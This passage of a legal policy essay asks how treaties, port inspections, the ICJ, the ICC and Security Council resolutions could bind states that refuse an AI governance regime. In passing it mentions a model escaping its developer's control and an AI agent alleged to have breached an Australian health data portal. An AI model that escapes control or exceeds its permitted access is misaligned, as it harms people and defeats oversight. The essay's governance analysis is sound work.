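But the court stated both customary duties as duties to protect the environment, and it could cite a long series of declarations, treaties and judgments to support them. A claimant worried about another danger, such as advanced AI, would need comparable evidence or a persuasive argument from the more general precedents. The court also relied on the environment's special status when it allowed every state to complain, because it treated the atmosphere and the high seas as commons in which all states have an interest.

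Scientific agreement mattered just as much. The court took its facts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main summaries governments approve line by line. Few states could deny in court what their own delegates had accepted, so the judges could call the risk "indisputably established" and set a stringent standard of care. Where experts disagree about how likely a disaster is, the precautionary approach would still count against doing nothing, but it would be much harder to show which precautions a careful government should have taken.

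The passage on non-parties is probably the hardest part to transfer to AI. It relies on comparing a non-party's conduct with more than thirty years of practice under treaties that nearly every state had joined. A new treaty would have no such record. If the states with the most relevant activity also stayed outside it, they could argue that the members' practice shows only what is reasonable for countries with little to give up.

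## Rules of the sea that reach states outside the treaties

At sea, governments attach conditions to things they control that a non-party's fishermen or shipowners need, such as a harbour. They rarely wait for a court to say what the non-party owes them. This approach has had a good deal of success in fishing and shipping, but governments have so far found much less to control on the deep seabed.

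### Who may fish a shared stock

Some fish stocks move between national waters and the high seas, where any country's ships may fish. The 1982 law of the sea convention obliges states to cooperate in conserving these stocks, and they mostly do so through regional bodies that set catch limits. By the early 1990s, some shipowners were avoiding the limits by registering their ships in countries that had not joined the relevant body. Governments negotiated the Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 partly to close this gap, and it took effect in December 2001.

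Article 8 of the agreement lets a state whose ships fish a regulated stock cooperate either by joining the regional body or by agreeing to apply the body's measures without joining. Only states that do one or the other may have access to the stock. Under Article 17, a state that does neither still has a duty to cooperate and must not authorise its ships to fish the stock.

This is close to a duty to join, but a government can avoid membership by following the catch limits as a non-member or by keeping its ships out of the fishery. The regional body must also be open to any state with a real interest in the fishery, though existing members may have already divided up the quota by the time a newcomer joins.

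These articles probably do not bind a state that never accepted the agreement. A treaty cannot bind outsiders just by mentioning them, even though these articles refer to "States" where others refer to "States Parties", and so could be read as addressed to every state. The drafters don't seem to have thought otherwise, because Article 33 requires parties to encourage non-parties to join and to take lawful measures to deter non-parties' ships from undermining the agreement. There would be little need for this if non-parties were already bound.

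A better argument starts from the 1982 convention, which far more states have joined. The agreement's objective is to conserve these stocks "through effective implementation" of the convention (Centre for International Law, *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, 2019). A court could therefore use the agreement to decide how much cooperation the convention requires, much as the law of the sea tribunal used the Paris temperature goal in 2024. A state that fished a collapsing stock, ignored the regional limits and refused to discuss them would probably lose such a case. It is much less certain that a court would exclude a state that had negotiated honestly and still disagreed about its quota. The convention gives every state's nationals a right to fish on the high seas and does not make membership of a regional body a condition.

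China, which has the largest distant-water fishing fleet, signed the agreement in 1996 but has not ratified it. In a statement on signing, reproduced by the legal publisher i-law, it said that foreign inspectors must keep within the limits of the flag state's authorisation. China has nonetheless joined the main tuna commissions in the Pacific, Atlantic and Indian Oceans, so their catch limits bind it. No regional body regulates the squid catch off Argentina, so China has no commission to join there, although hundreds of ships, many of them Chinese, gather each season just outside national waters.

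If a state ignores a regional fisheries body, the body's members may refuse to let that state's ships land their catch or may stop buying its fish. In 1996 the commission for Atlantic tuna told its members to ban imports of bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, because ships registered there were ignoring its limits. All three countries later joined the commission. The bans probably contributed, but some owners moved their ships to another country's register.

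The nearest AI counterpart would be a rule that only states applying a regime's limits may obtain the computing power needed for frontier training. Members would have to control sales of advanced chips and access to large cloud services. In one respect this would be easier than policing fishing, because far fewer companies make the chips than operate fishing boats. It could work against most countries, but not easily against the United States, whose companies design most of these chips and run the largest cloud services. The legal position would also be weaker. States can plausibly say that nobody may fish on the high seas except on shared terms, because no state owns them. That argument doesn't extend to a data centre on a state's own territory.

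### Inspection in port

A merchant ship has the nationality of the country where its owner registers it, which is called its flag state. Owners can choose almost any register, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together account for well over a third of the world's tonnage. If a ship only had to follow the treaties its flag state had accepted, owners could avoid a costly rule by registering in a state that had not accepted it.

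A state can apply treaty rules to ships of non-parties when they enter its ports, because ports are part of its territory and it may set conditions for entry. Several shipping treaties require their parties to give "no more favourable treatment" to these ships. RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties* lists such clauses in treaties on safety, pollution, crew training, hull paint and ballast water. In SuperyachtNews's *No more favourable treatment*, Dick Welsh, director of the Isle of Man Ship Registry, says that without this principle flag states could circumvent the conventions worldwide.

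The main pollution treaty, known as MARPOL, shows how the principle works. Article 5 requires parties to accept the certificates that other parties issue to their ships (Overheid.nl, 2026). An inspector who boards a party's ship can therefore start with its papers, and usually looks further only if something seems wrong. A non-party's ship has no such certificate, so the inspector has to judge from its condition and any other documents whether it is about as safe and clean as the treaty requires. If it isn't, the port can detain it until the owner fixes the problem.

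The treaty binds the port state, which has ratified it, but not the flag state. European and Canadian port authorities follow the same approach under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. According to the text in Tax-Fin-Lex's *Uredba o ratifikaciji Pariškega memoranduma o soglasju glede nadzora*, each authority applies only the treaties and amendments that its own state has accepted, but it also applies them to ships of states that have not joined them.

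Refusing to ratify therefore protects a country's shipowners very little. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which sets standards for seafarers' pay and living conditions, does not directly apply to ships from countries that have not ratified it, according to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Is the MLC 2006 relevant for shipowners*. But ports in countries that have ratified it can still inspect those ships. The United States has not ratified the convention, but its Coast Guard offers American shipowners a voluntary certificate of compliance that they can show foreign inspectors.

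A ship can avoid these inspections by staying away from members' ports. Many of the ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil do this, sailing only between countries that tolerate them.

For AI, a country could apply its safety rules to any foreign model offered to its residents, as the EU already does under the AI Act. Developers would have to comply to sell there, and the more customers the country has, the harder its market would be to give up. But a company can train a powerful model and use it only at home or inside its own offices, where no foreign regulator can reach it. If the model were stolen or escaped the company's control, it could still harm people in countries where the company had never sold it.

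A port inspector can also test a ship's pumps, while a regulator may see only the outputs of a model hosted on foreign servers. The regulator could require training records and safety tests as a condition of sale, but would have trouble checking whether they were complete. It would have more power over models running in data centres on its own territory, so cloud services resemble ports more closely than app stores do.

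*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) draws partly on shipping in its proposal to certify whole countries. Certifying countries would be harsher than inspecting ships in port, because a well-run ship can pass inspection whatever its flag, while a careful developer in an uncertified country would be shut out along with careless ones.

### Amendments that bind members who stay silent

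Technical rules go out of date, and amending a treaty can take longer than writing it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that oversees MARPOL, had this problem with its early conventions. An amendment often took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had expressly accepted it. The number of acceptances required grew as more states joined, and IMO notes that an amendment normally needed more than the original convention had needed to enter into force. Many governments had no objection to an amendment but never got round to accepting it.

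In the 1970s IMO turned to tacit acceptance, under which a government that does nothing accepts the amendment. According to IMO, two-thirds of the parties present and voting must first adopt an amendment to MARPOL. It then counts as accepted after at least ten months, unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties whose combined merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Six months after that, it binds every party except those that formally objected.

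States agree to this procedure when they ratify MARPOL. It binds governments that are slow or indifferent, but a government can opt out of an amendment by objecting in writing. Under Article 16 of MARPOL, a party that has rejected an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment. Other parties must then treat its ships in their ports no more favourably under the new rule than ships from states that accepted it. The objecting government does not have to enforce the rule, but its shipowners still have to follow it on most of their voyages.

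### The Net-Zero Framework

This procedure is now at the centre of a dispute over the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut shipping emissions. The framework would limit the greenhouse gases that ships emit per unit of energy, and the limit would become stricter each year. Ships over the limit would have to pay, partly into a new international fund that would reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. The rules would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tons, whatever their flag. The IMO says these ships produce more than 85 percent of the sector's emissions.

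In April 2025 the organisation's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with the United States absent. BIMCO, a large shipowners' association, considers the vote less impressive than it sounds because many states with strong views abstained (*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting*, 2025).

On 10 October, a few days before the session that was to adopt the framework, the US State Department threatened to retaliate against any country that voted for it, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. The possible measures included port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials.

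The United States belongs to the part of MARPOL that the framework would amend, so it could have exempted itself with a written objection. But an objection would have achieved little, because foreign ports could still have applied the rules to American ships, and most of the country's seaborne trade travels on foreign ships, whose owners would have passed on the cost. The United States could avoid that cost only by stopping other governments from adopting the framework.

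During the session the United States proposed replacing tacit with explicit acceptance, which would require two-thirds of the parties to confirm in writing after the vote. According to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, the United States called this a simple way to address concerns about a divisive measure and accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to stifle debate. Denmark, Kenya and others wanted to keep the usual procedure, and Brazil said that explicit acceptance sometimes doesn't work. According to the IMO's website, most amendments that needed explicit acceptance never took effect.

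The committee never voted on the proposal. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Lloyd's List reports that 21 countries abstained and eight were absent. China and Russia voted for the delay. The EU countries voted against it, except Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries and abstained.

The voting rules helped the opponents. Adopting the framework required two-thirds of the votes cast by the 108 parties to the annex it would have amended. Adjourning required only a simple majority, and any member of the organisation could vote. At least 127 countries voted or abstained on adjournment, so some of them were not parties to the annex.

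It is hard to say how much the American threats mattered. Support was already thin in April, the cleaner fuels were scarce and expensive, and oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose the plan. But the United States kept making threats, which suggests it thought they worked.

In March 2026 it asked the IMO to abandon the framework. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the committee left the draft unchanged at its spring session, but that governments could propose amendments before the next one. That session opened in London on 30 November, and 4 December was reserved for resuming the adjourned meeting and voting. The committee used that day for its ordinary business instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). By then several delegations were also arguing that MARPOL's air pollution annex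 could not be used to impose compulsory payments.

Before the closing session, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reported that by 3 December the governments had reopened the emission targets and part of the pricing system, and that observers expected the rules to start in 2029 instead of 2027. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, had warned that governments would have to circulate any substantial changes for six months before adopting them (*IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

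The next day the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission, Laura DiBella, told the Financial Times that she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan. Shah summarised the interview for Reuters in *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*. Flag states are an obvious target because a few of them hold enough tonnage to come close to blocking an amendment by objecting to it.

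BIMCO stresses that the committee never decided to abandon tacit acceptance, so the dispute set no precedent for ordinary amendments. The procedure seems to work well for routine changes that most governments can accept. It did much less to overcome organised opposition from a powerful member, because the opponents focused on preventing adoption.

An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a cap on training. Its drafters would have to decide how much weight each member's objection carries. If they counted computing power as MARPOL counts tonnage, the United States could probably block any change alone, since by most estimates it hosts well over half of the world's AI computing capacity. If they counted only states, members with no large developers could lower the cap for those that have them, and the United States would be unlikely to join.

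The procedure would also need enforcement similar to port inspection, or a member could object to a new cap and keep training under the old one. For example, cloud companies in the other member states could refuse to run any model that exceeded the new cap. Even then, MARPOL's minimum of sixteen months between adoption and entry into force would be far too long for frontier AI.

### Mining the deep seabed

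The seabed beyond national waters holds potato-sized lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese. Article 136 of the law of the sea convention declares this seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim any part of it, and anyone who wants to mine it needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which is supposed to share the benefits among all countries.

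The United States voted for a General Assembly declaration that proclaimed the same principle in 1970. But Congress passed its own mining law in 1980. Two years later President Reagan refused to sign the convention, mainly because of its mining rules, which limited production and required companies to share technology. In 1994 governments rewrote the rules to satisfy the United States and other industrial countries. They dropped the technology requirement and the production limits, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. Most of the other industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

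The United States issues its own licences for deep-sea mining under the 1980 law. The defence company Lockheed Martin has held American exploration licences in the Pacific since 1984. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing, and days later a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for the first American permit to mine commercially in international waters. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, allowed companies to apply for exploration and mining rights together, and The Metals Company submitted a new application covering a larger area. The Seabed Authority still had not finished its own rules for commercial mining after more than a decade of drafting.

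The United States argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that it never accepted the authority's control over it. The authority's secretary-general replied that no state may mine outside the convention, and China said that Trump's order violated international law. It is widely regarded as customary law that no state may own the deep seabed, and the American statute itself disclaims ownership. But since the early 1980s the United States has openly rejected the separate rule that only the authority may permit mining, so it has an unusually good case for being a persistent objector if that rule has become customary.

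The convention's members can respond to mining outside its rules. Article 137 forbids them to recognise rights to minerals taken from the seabed this way. The Metals Company also depends on businesses in member countries. Its mining ship belongs to Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, and a Japanese smelter has tested processing the rocks. Switzerland and Japan could stop these companies from helping. The authority has some power over The Metals Company itself, because the company's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the authority. In July 2025 the authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. These measures might not stop a project that used American ships and smelters.

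The nearest AI counterpart would be a treaty that declared the most advanced AI a common heritage and gave one international laboratory the sole right to develop it. Such a treaty would be harder to defend than the seabed regime, because frontier developers work on the territory of states that already have authority over them. Member states could refuse to buy services from unauthorised models or to protect their developers' patents and copyrights. To stop the training, they would need to control the supply of chips and of the machines that make them. Even that might come too late to stop a holdout that had already filled its data centres with chips.

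## International courts and states that reject them

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but it can rule only on states that have agreed to its jurisdiction. A government alarmed by a holdout's AI development could therefore get a ruling there only if the holdout had consented. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, including some whose countries never joined it.

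### How a state comes before the International Court of Justice

UNCTAD's *International Court of Justice* (2003), a UN training text, lists four ways a state can accept the court's jurisdiction, meaning its authority to decide a case. A state can agree with another state to submit a particular dispute. It can join a treaty with a clause that sends members' disputes about the treaty to the court. It can make a standing declaration that accepts cases from any other state that has made one. It can also accept a case already filed against it, though few states do.

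Lawyers call the system of standing declarations "compulsory jurisdiction". The term is misleading because each government chooses whether to make a declaration, what to exclude from it and when to end it. The United States ended its declaration in 1986, after Nicaragua used it to sue over American support for armed rebels. China has no declaration in force.

A treaty clause can give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over a state that has made no declaration accepting it. In 1992 Libya used a clause in an aviation safety treaty to sue the United States in a dispute over the Lockerbie bombing suspects. But such a clause covers only disputes about its own treaty. No treaty in force regulates frontier AI training as such, so a claimant would have trouble finding a clause that could bring the United States or China before the court over such training.

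### Suing a state that helps the holdout

The claimant might instead sue the Netherlands for helping the United States to endanger the world. The Netherlands has made a standing declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, and machines from the Dutch company ASML are used to make the chips in American data centres. But the judges would first have to decide whether the United States, which would not be a party to the case, had broken the law.

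In *Monetary Gold Removed from Rome in 1943* (1954), the International Court of Justice refused to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, because Albania had not consented to the court's jurisdiction. German forces had taken the gold during the war, and an arbitrator later found that it had belonged to Albania. Britain claimed the gold as part of the compensation that Albania owed for the mines in the Corfu Channel. Italy claimed it as redress for an Albanian law of January 1945, which Italy said had wronged it. Britain, France, the United States and Italy all accepted the court's jurisdiction, but Albania did not take part in the case.

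Italy had brought the case, but then asked whether the court could hear it without Albania. The judges agreed unanimously that they could not decide Italy's claim, because they would have had to rule that Albania had acted unlawfully. Albania's interests would then have formed "the very subject-matter of the decision", even though the judgment would not have bound Albania.

The rule does not block every case that affects an absent state. In 1992 the court let Nauru sue Australia over damage from phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for governing the island. The judges could assess Australia's conduct without first ruling on Britain's or New Zealand's. The court might therefore hear a claim that the Netherlands had failed to assess the risks of its own exports, but it would probably decline to hear a claim that the Netherlands was an accomplice to American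 wrongdoing.

### Grave breaches and missing consent

At least one state has sought an exception for the most serious violations. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over atrocities in Congolese territory and offered the court eleven grounds for jurisdiction. One was a clause in the Genocide Convention, but Rwanda had excluded that clause when it joined. Congo argued that the exclusion was void because the ban on genocide is a peremptory norm, from which no state may exempt itself.

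In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2006), the International Court of Justice accepted that the ban on genocide is a peremptory norm but dismissed Congo's case against Rwanda by fifteen votes to two. The judges held that a peremptory norm cannot by itself give the court jurisdiction, and that no such norm obliges a state to let the court settle a dispute about genocide. Congo has since filed another case against Rwanda, and consent is again the central issue, according to *Between Justice and Jurisdiction* from IDSA, an Indian defence institute.

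The court also stressed in 2006 that states are responsible for unlawful acts whether or not they accept its jurisdiction. A government could thus owe other states a duty on AI, even a peremptory one, that no court could hear a complaint about.

### The Marshall Islands cases

The closest precedent for a lawsuit over AI risk is a set of cases brought by the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958. On 24 April 2014 the country filed nine applications at the International Court of Justice, one against each nuclear-armed state (Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*). It accused them of failing to negotiate on disarmament, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, it argued, customary law required.

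Only Britain, India and Pakistan had standing declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. The other six, including the United States and China, did not agree to appear, so those cases never began.

The court dismissed the remaining three cases in October 2016 because it found no legal dispute between the parties. In the British case, the judges said that a dispute exists only if the defendant knew, or must have known, that the claimant opposed its position, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016). In 2013 the Marshall Islands had urged nuclear powers to "intensify efforts" on disarmament, which the judges read as an appeal, not an accusation. It accused them of breaking the law at a conference in Mexico in February 2014, but Britain was not there, and the speech did not say what Britain had done wrong. Votes on UN resolutions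 did not establish a dispute either, because a single resolution often contains many different proposals.

The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided the case. In his dissent, Vice-President Yusuf objected that the court had invented the awareness requirement. *Nuclear Weapons and the Court*, a scholarly comment, argues that the 2014 speech was enough, given the long public disagreement about disarmament. This seems right, since Britain almost certainly knew that non-nuclear states thought it was doing too little.

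A government suing over AI could easily avoid this problem by sending the other state a diplomatic note that identified the conduct, named the obligation and asked for a reply. A general speech at an AI summit would not be enough.

Britain also raised an objection that would be harder to meet, arguing that the court could not judge its failure to negotiate without judging the nuclear powers that were absent from the case. The judges never had to rule on that argument. The same difficulty would arise if a claimant accused one government of blocking a limit on AI training that several others had also refused to discuss.

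A state can also change its declaration before anyone sues. In February 2017 Britain excluded claims about nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consented to the court's jurisdiction and joined the case. It also now requires six months' notice of any claim, which gives it time to add further exclusions. A government with large AI developers could protect itself from claims about AI in the same way.

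### Opinions that need no consent

The UN General Assembly can avoid the problem of consent by asking the court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. The Assembly can ask any legal question, and no state has a veto. UN agencies can also ask, but only about their own work. In 1996 the court refused to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, but answered a similar question from the Assembly the same day. A request about frontier AI should therefore come from the Assembly.

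A state's objection rarely stops the court. Britain objected when the Assembly asked the court about the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. The court answered anyway in 2019 and said Britain must give up the islands as rapidly as possible. Britain rejected the opinion at first, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty to Mauritius. The opinion probably contributed to this, slowly and alongside years of diplomatic pressure.

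An advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice could say what existing law requires of the United States and China, including whether they must negotiate. The court could not write a new treaty or set a limit on computation that existing law does not contain. The Marshall Islands' experience suggests that an opinion might have little effect. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court said unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. Twenty years later, it dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases over this obligation without deciding whether states had met it.

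### Trying citizens of non-members

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, has 125 parties, but the United States, China, Russia and Israel are not among them. Under Article 12, the court can try a citizen of a member state for crimes committed anywhere. It can also try a citizen of any state for most of these crimes if they took place on a member's territory. Afghanistan's membership therefore exposed American personnel there to investigation.

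Article 13(b) of the Rome Statute lets the UN Security Council refer a situation to the International Criminal Court even if the crimes took place in a non-member state. In 2005 the Council referred the conflict in Darfur and ordered Sudan, which had not ratified the statute, to cooperate. The court later issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. Jordan did not arrest him when he visited in March 2017, arguing that a serving head of state has immunity abroad.

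The court's appeals judges ruled against Jordan in May 2019 for two reasons. They held that customary law gives a head of state immunity before another country's courts but not before an international court. They also held that the Council had obliged Sudan to cooperate as fully as a member of the court, so Sudan could not rely on its president's immunity against the court or against Jordan acting on the court's behalf.

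The second reason is easier to defend because it depends on the Council's authority over Sudan. The first would also cover leaders of non-member states that the Council has never referred to the court, such as Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu, and critics say too little state practice supported it. Bashir lost power in April 2019, but he has never appeared in The Hague.

The United States objects that a treaty it never joined cannot expose its citizens to prosecution by the International Criminal Court. The court's usual answer is that a state may try foreigners for crimes on its own territory, the power Turkey used after the *Lotus* collision, and so may delegate that power to a court it shares with other states. On this view, the court tries individuals, and the defendant's country acquires no obligations under the treaty.

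This answer works well when a soldier disobeys orders and kills prisoners. It works less well when the defendant carried out official policy, because the judges may then have to assess the conduct of a government that is not before them. Yet national courts already try enemy soldiers for war crimes committed under orders. The United States has also applied its objection selectively. Russia had not joined the court either, but JNS's *US sanctions entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* notes that the Biden administration gave the court evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine in 2023.

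The International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin does not make Russia a member. Russia pays the court nothing, has no duty under the Rome Statute to arrest anyone or hand over evidence, and has no vote on the court's budget or judges. The court depends on members to arrest suspects who enter their territory, and they sometimes refuse. Tajikistan, then a member, did not arrest Putin when he visited in October 2025.

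### Sanctions and withdrawals

In July 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign against the International Criminal Court. US officials would press member states to leave and would sanction organisations that worked with the court, according to The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, an Associated Press report. The United States had already sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors. On 9 October it sanctioned the whole court (IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026)).

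The order freezes the court's property in the United States and forbids Americans to do business with it without a licence. The US government issued a 180-day licence for activities needed to keep the court operating, and another for cloud and software services, according to a State Department fact sheet reproduced in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026). The fact sheet says the first licence is meant to give the court's members time to address American concerns, and that the government may adjust it depending on their progress. Canada, Japan, Britain and five EU countries issued a joint statement of support for the court.

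A body that inspected AI developers could be just as vulnerable. It would need computers, cloud services and banking, and American companies provide many of these. The United States could refuse to join the regime and then make it hard for the members to run it.

Seven countries are leaving the court. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their departure in 2025 and accused the court of neocolonial repression. Chad, Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan followed after the American campaign began, according to Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026). Chad's foreign minister said that an American official had called on 23 July and asked his government to reconsider its membership. Four days after the call, Chad said it would leave.

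Tajikistan's decision to withdraw is harder to explain. It gave notice on 20 November 2026, eight months after the court found that it had breached its duty to arrest Putin. But Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026) notes that the official statements do not establish that finding as the reason. Most members have stayed so far, although American pressure has clearly influenced at least one government.

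### What Duterte's trial says about leaving

Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, a state's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court takes effect a year after notice. The state remains bound by the obligations it acquired as a member, and the court may continue with matters it was already considering.

The trial of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, which opened on 30 November 2026, depends on this article. The Philippines left the court on 17 March 2019, and the charges cover killings from November 2011 to 16 March 2019, its last day as a member, according to Radio Generation's *ICC set to begin historic trial of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte* (2026). Duterte remained president until 2022, but the court cannot try him for killings in the Philippines during those last three years.

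Rodrigo Duterte's lawyers argued that the International Criminal Court had acted too late. The prosecutor had begun a preliminary examination in February 2018, before the Philippines gave notice of withdrawal, but judges did not authorise a full investigation until 2021. Pre-trial judges rejected the argument in October 2025 because they considered the preliminary examination sufficient.

Domestic politics mattered as much as the law. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had long refused to cooperate with the court, but his government handed Duterte over in March 2025, after their families had fallen out.

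An AI treaty could include a similar article. If a state hid a large training run while it was a member and then left, the others could still investigate that run and demand compensation for any damage. They could not use the article to stop a new run started after the exit date, and the new run would usually be the more urgent problem for a regime that sets limits.

### An AI system trained in one country that does harm in another

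In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Myanmar is not a member of the International Criminal Court, but Bangladesh is. In 2018 the court's judges held that it had jurisdiction over the deportation because part of the crime took place in Bangladesh, where the victims completed the crossing.

By the same reasoning, an officer in a non-member state who used an AI system to attack hospitals in a member state could face trial in The Hague. Article 12 refers to the place where the "conduct" occurred, so the officer might argue that only the damage occurred abroad. The *Lotus* judgment would help the prosecution. The French officer was aboard his own ship, but the judges allowed Turkey to treat the offence as having taken place on the Turkish ship, where people died.

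Most AI accidents would fall outside the court's jurisdiction for other reasons. Prosecutors normally have to prove that the defendant intended the crime and knew what would happen, so carelessness is not enough. The court cannot try companies, and it may prosecute a non-member's citizens for aggression only if the Security Council refers the case. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal, as Australia alleges, the harm reached a member's territory, but the incident does not resemble a war crime.

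A group of states could go further and make it a crime to recklessly release a dangerous model. They could apply this law to foreigners whose models caused deaths on their territory, either in their own courts or in one they set up together. They would not need the consent of a state that refused to join. That state's developers would risk arrest whenever they travelled to a member state, and a company with offices or customers there could face large fines.

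A state that refuses to join could still protect accused citizens who stay at home. China does not extradite its own citizens. The United States sometimes does, but usually only for conduct that is a crime both there and in the requesting country, and it has no crime of recklessly releasing an AI system.

The territorial rule is weakest before any harm has occurred. A model still in training in Texas has harmed nobody in Kenya, so Kenyan prosecutors would have no crime on their territory to charge. They might claim that the training threatened Kenya's security, a ground that states have traditionally used to punish foreigners for espionage or counterfeiting their currency. Extending that ground to ordinary commercial development would be a large step, and the United States would contest it.

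## Security Council decisions that bind every state

The United Nations Security Council can impose a legal duty on a state even if that state has not joined a treaty on the subject and has not yet harmed anyone. The Council has five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and ten others that the General Assembly elects to two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, including those it took no part in voting on.

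A voluntarist can accept that Council decisions bind every UN member, because all 193 consented to the Charter when they joined. But a member cannot opt out of a Council decision, whereas a party to the shipping treaty MARPOL can reject an amendment by objecting in writing.

### What the Charter requires

The Council usually imposes duties under Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these, and "threat to the peace" is the broadest. Article 41 then allows measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade or communications. Under Article 103, Charter obligations override conflicting obligations in other treaties, so a government could not use a trade agreement to justify chip sales that the Council had banned.

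States normally have to comply when the Council "decides" in a resolution that they shall do something, but when it "calls upon" them to do it, it is usually only urging them.

A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. States involved in a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but this rule does not apply to votes under Chapter VII, so the United States could veto measures directed at itself. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto, but it cannot overturn the veto.

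Resolutions usually address "all States", which leaves Taiwan's position unclear. Taiwan, the main maker of advanced chips, has had no UN seat since 1971 but has generally applied Council sanctions.

### A court for Yugoslavia

In May 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 827, which created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and required every state to cooperate with it. A treaty would have taken years, and the governments whose officials were likely defendants could have refused to join.

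Duško Tadić, the first defendant to stand trial at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), argued that the Council had no power to create a court. The trial judges declined to review the Council's decision, but the appeals judges reviewed it in ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They held that creating the tribunal fell "squarely within the powers of the Security Council under Article 41", according to Human Rights Watch's case law digest, *Jurisdiction*. Article 41 does not mention courts, but the judges read its list of measures as examples.

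The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges also said that the Council's discretion is limited, because it must respect the Charter's purposes and principles. This part of the ruling is hard to use because no outside court has automatic authority to strike down a Council decision, and the judges were deciding whether their own court had been lawfully created.

The ruling would help anyone who wanted the Council to set up an AI inspectorate without a treaty. The tribunal eventually accounted for all 161 people it had indicted. Much of the pressure to hand them over came from the United States, which made aid conditional on their surrender, and from the European Union, which made membership conditional on it.

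### Laws that every country had to pass

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Unlike the tribunal, which dealt with one region's wars, the resolution applied everywhere and had no end date. It required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge.

Much of this came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing. The treaty needed 22 ratifications to enter into force and at that point had four. The Council made several of the treaty's main duties binding on every state but only called on states to join the treaty. It also left out the treaty's description of terrorist acts, so each government applied its own, and some used the new laws against political opponents.

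In April 2004 the Council used the same method against weapons of mass destruction. A network led by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, using private companies in several countries. Resolution 1540 required every state to prohibit non-state actors, such as terrorists and smugglers, from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States also had to secure dangerous materials and control their export. These duties applied to India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the resolution did not require them to join the treaty or give up their own weapons.

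### Treaty terms for North Korea and Lebanon

Resolution 1718 went further, though it targeted only one state. The Council adopted it in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. It demanded that North Korea return to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and decided that the country must abandon its nuclear weapons and act strictly in accordance with the obligations of the treaty's members. North Korea had to follow the treaty's rules whether or not its withdrawal was valid.

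This is the closest the Council has come to imposing a duty to join a regime, and it did not work. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in 2009 and had tested five more devices by 2017. Other countries had to apply the accompanying sanctions, which made North Korea's programme more expensive. In March 2024 Russia, by then receiving North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

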